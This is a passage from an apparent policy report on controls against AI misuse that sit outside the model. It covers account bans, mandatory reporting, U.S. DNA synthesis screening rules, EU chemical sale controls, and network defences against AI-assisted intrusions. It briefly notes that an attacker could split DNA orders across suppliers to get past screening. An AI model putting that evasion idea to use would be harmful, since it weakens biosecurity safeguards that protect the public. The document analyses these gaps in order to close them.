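The evidence is mainly individual cases, and in most of them the user moved to another hosted account. Van Rootselaar, Alibaba and the operator of the chikungunya platform all returned to the same company's models after a ban. Hugging Face moved to a model on its own computers, but it did so because of refusals. De Mello Barreto warns that banned users can migrate to other models but gives no figures. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that bans move people between accounts than the claim that monitoring drives them offline.

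A strict reporting law could also make misuse less visible even if no user changed their behaviour, because providers might redesign their services. A company that must report whatever it finds may prefer a design that prevents it from finding anything. It could put the model on users' own devices, or eventually use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Police would then need the user's device to read a conversation, as they do with local models today.

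### Screening DNA orders

Someone who uses AI to design a virus still has to make it, and the easiest way is often to order synthetic DNA. A supplier can compare the order with dangerous sequences and check the customer, whether the design came from Claude, a local model or a textbook.

In the United States, this screening is becoming compulsory for federally funded research but not for everyone else. The White House issued a national policy on November 5, 2026, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements:

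- Scientists with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers and report flagged orders.
- Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised.

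Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding and be shut out of federal grants for up to five years. The rules don't apply to privately funded laboratories and individuals. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close that gap, but neither has become law. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine them into a single law covering all suppliers.

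Eight years is much longer than the 30 days for which providers keep many chats. The longer period is easier to defend for DNA orders, because they reveal much less about a person's private life than chats do and most of the customers are professionals.

American experts quoted in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, describe other weaknesses in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States, doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use and leaves open other ways of modifying DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the agency responsible will get enough money.

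*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes government work on screening in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. It argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers.

Reporting matters as much as refusal. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. Suppose an attacker picks suppliers at random and 90% of them would catch the order. If those suppliers only refuse, the attacker has a 41% chance of finding one that accepts within five attempts. If they also alert the authorities, the attacker has only a 10% chance of getting the DNA before the first alert.

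### Other checks outside the model

Social platforms can detect what people do with a model's output, as Instagram did with Steven Anderegg. Bill C-34 would extend its guidelines on notifying police to social media companies, but its new duties wouldn't apply to private messages like the ones Anderegg used to send his images. Canada has a separate law on reporting child sexual abuse material.

Controls on chemicals apply at the point of sale. The European Union bars ordinary buyers from getting the most dangerous concentrations of several chemicals used in explosives, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Such rules can stop a bomb-maker even if nobody has examined their computer, though they can't do much to prevent poisoning with an ordinary household product.

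Network defence also works regardless of which model an attacker uses. The Russian spies whose AI agents kept rebuilding their malware couldn't so easily hide what they did after breaking in, such as copying entire mailboxes from drone manufacturers. Software that looks for unusual bulk downloads might detect the copying even if the malware was new.

Companies can also make stolen credentials less useful. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These tokens let a program into an account without a password. If they had expired within an hour, the criminals would have had much less time to use them, whichever AI model they were using.
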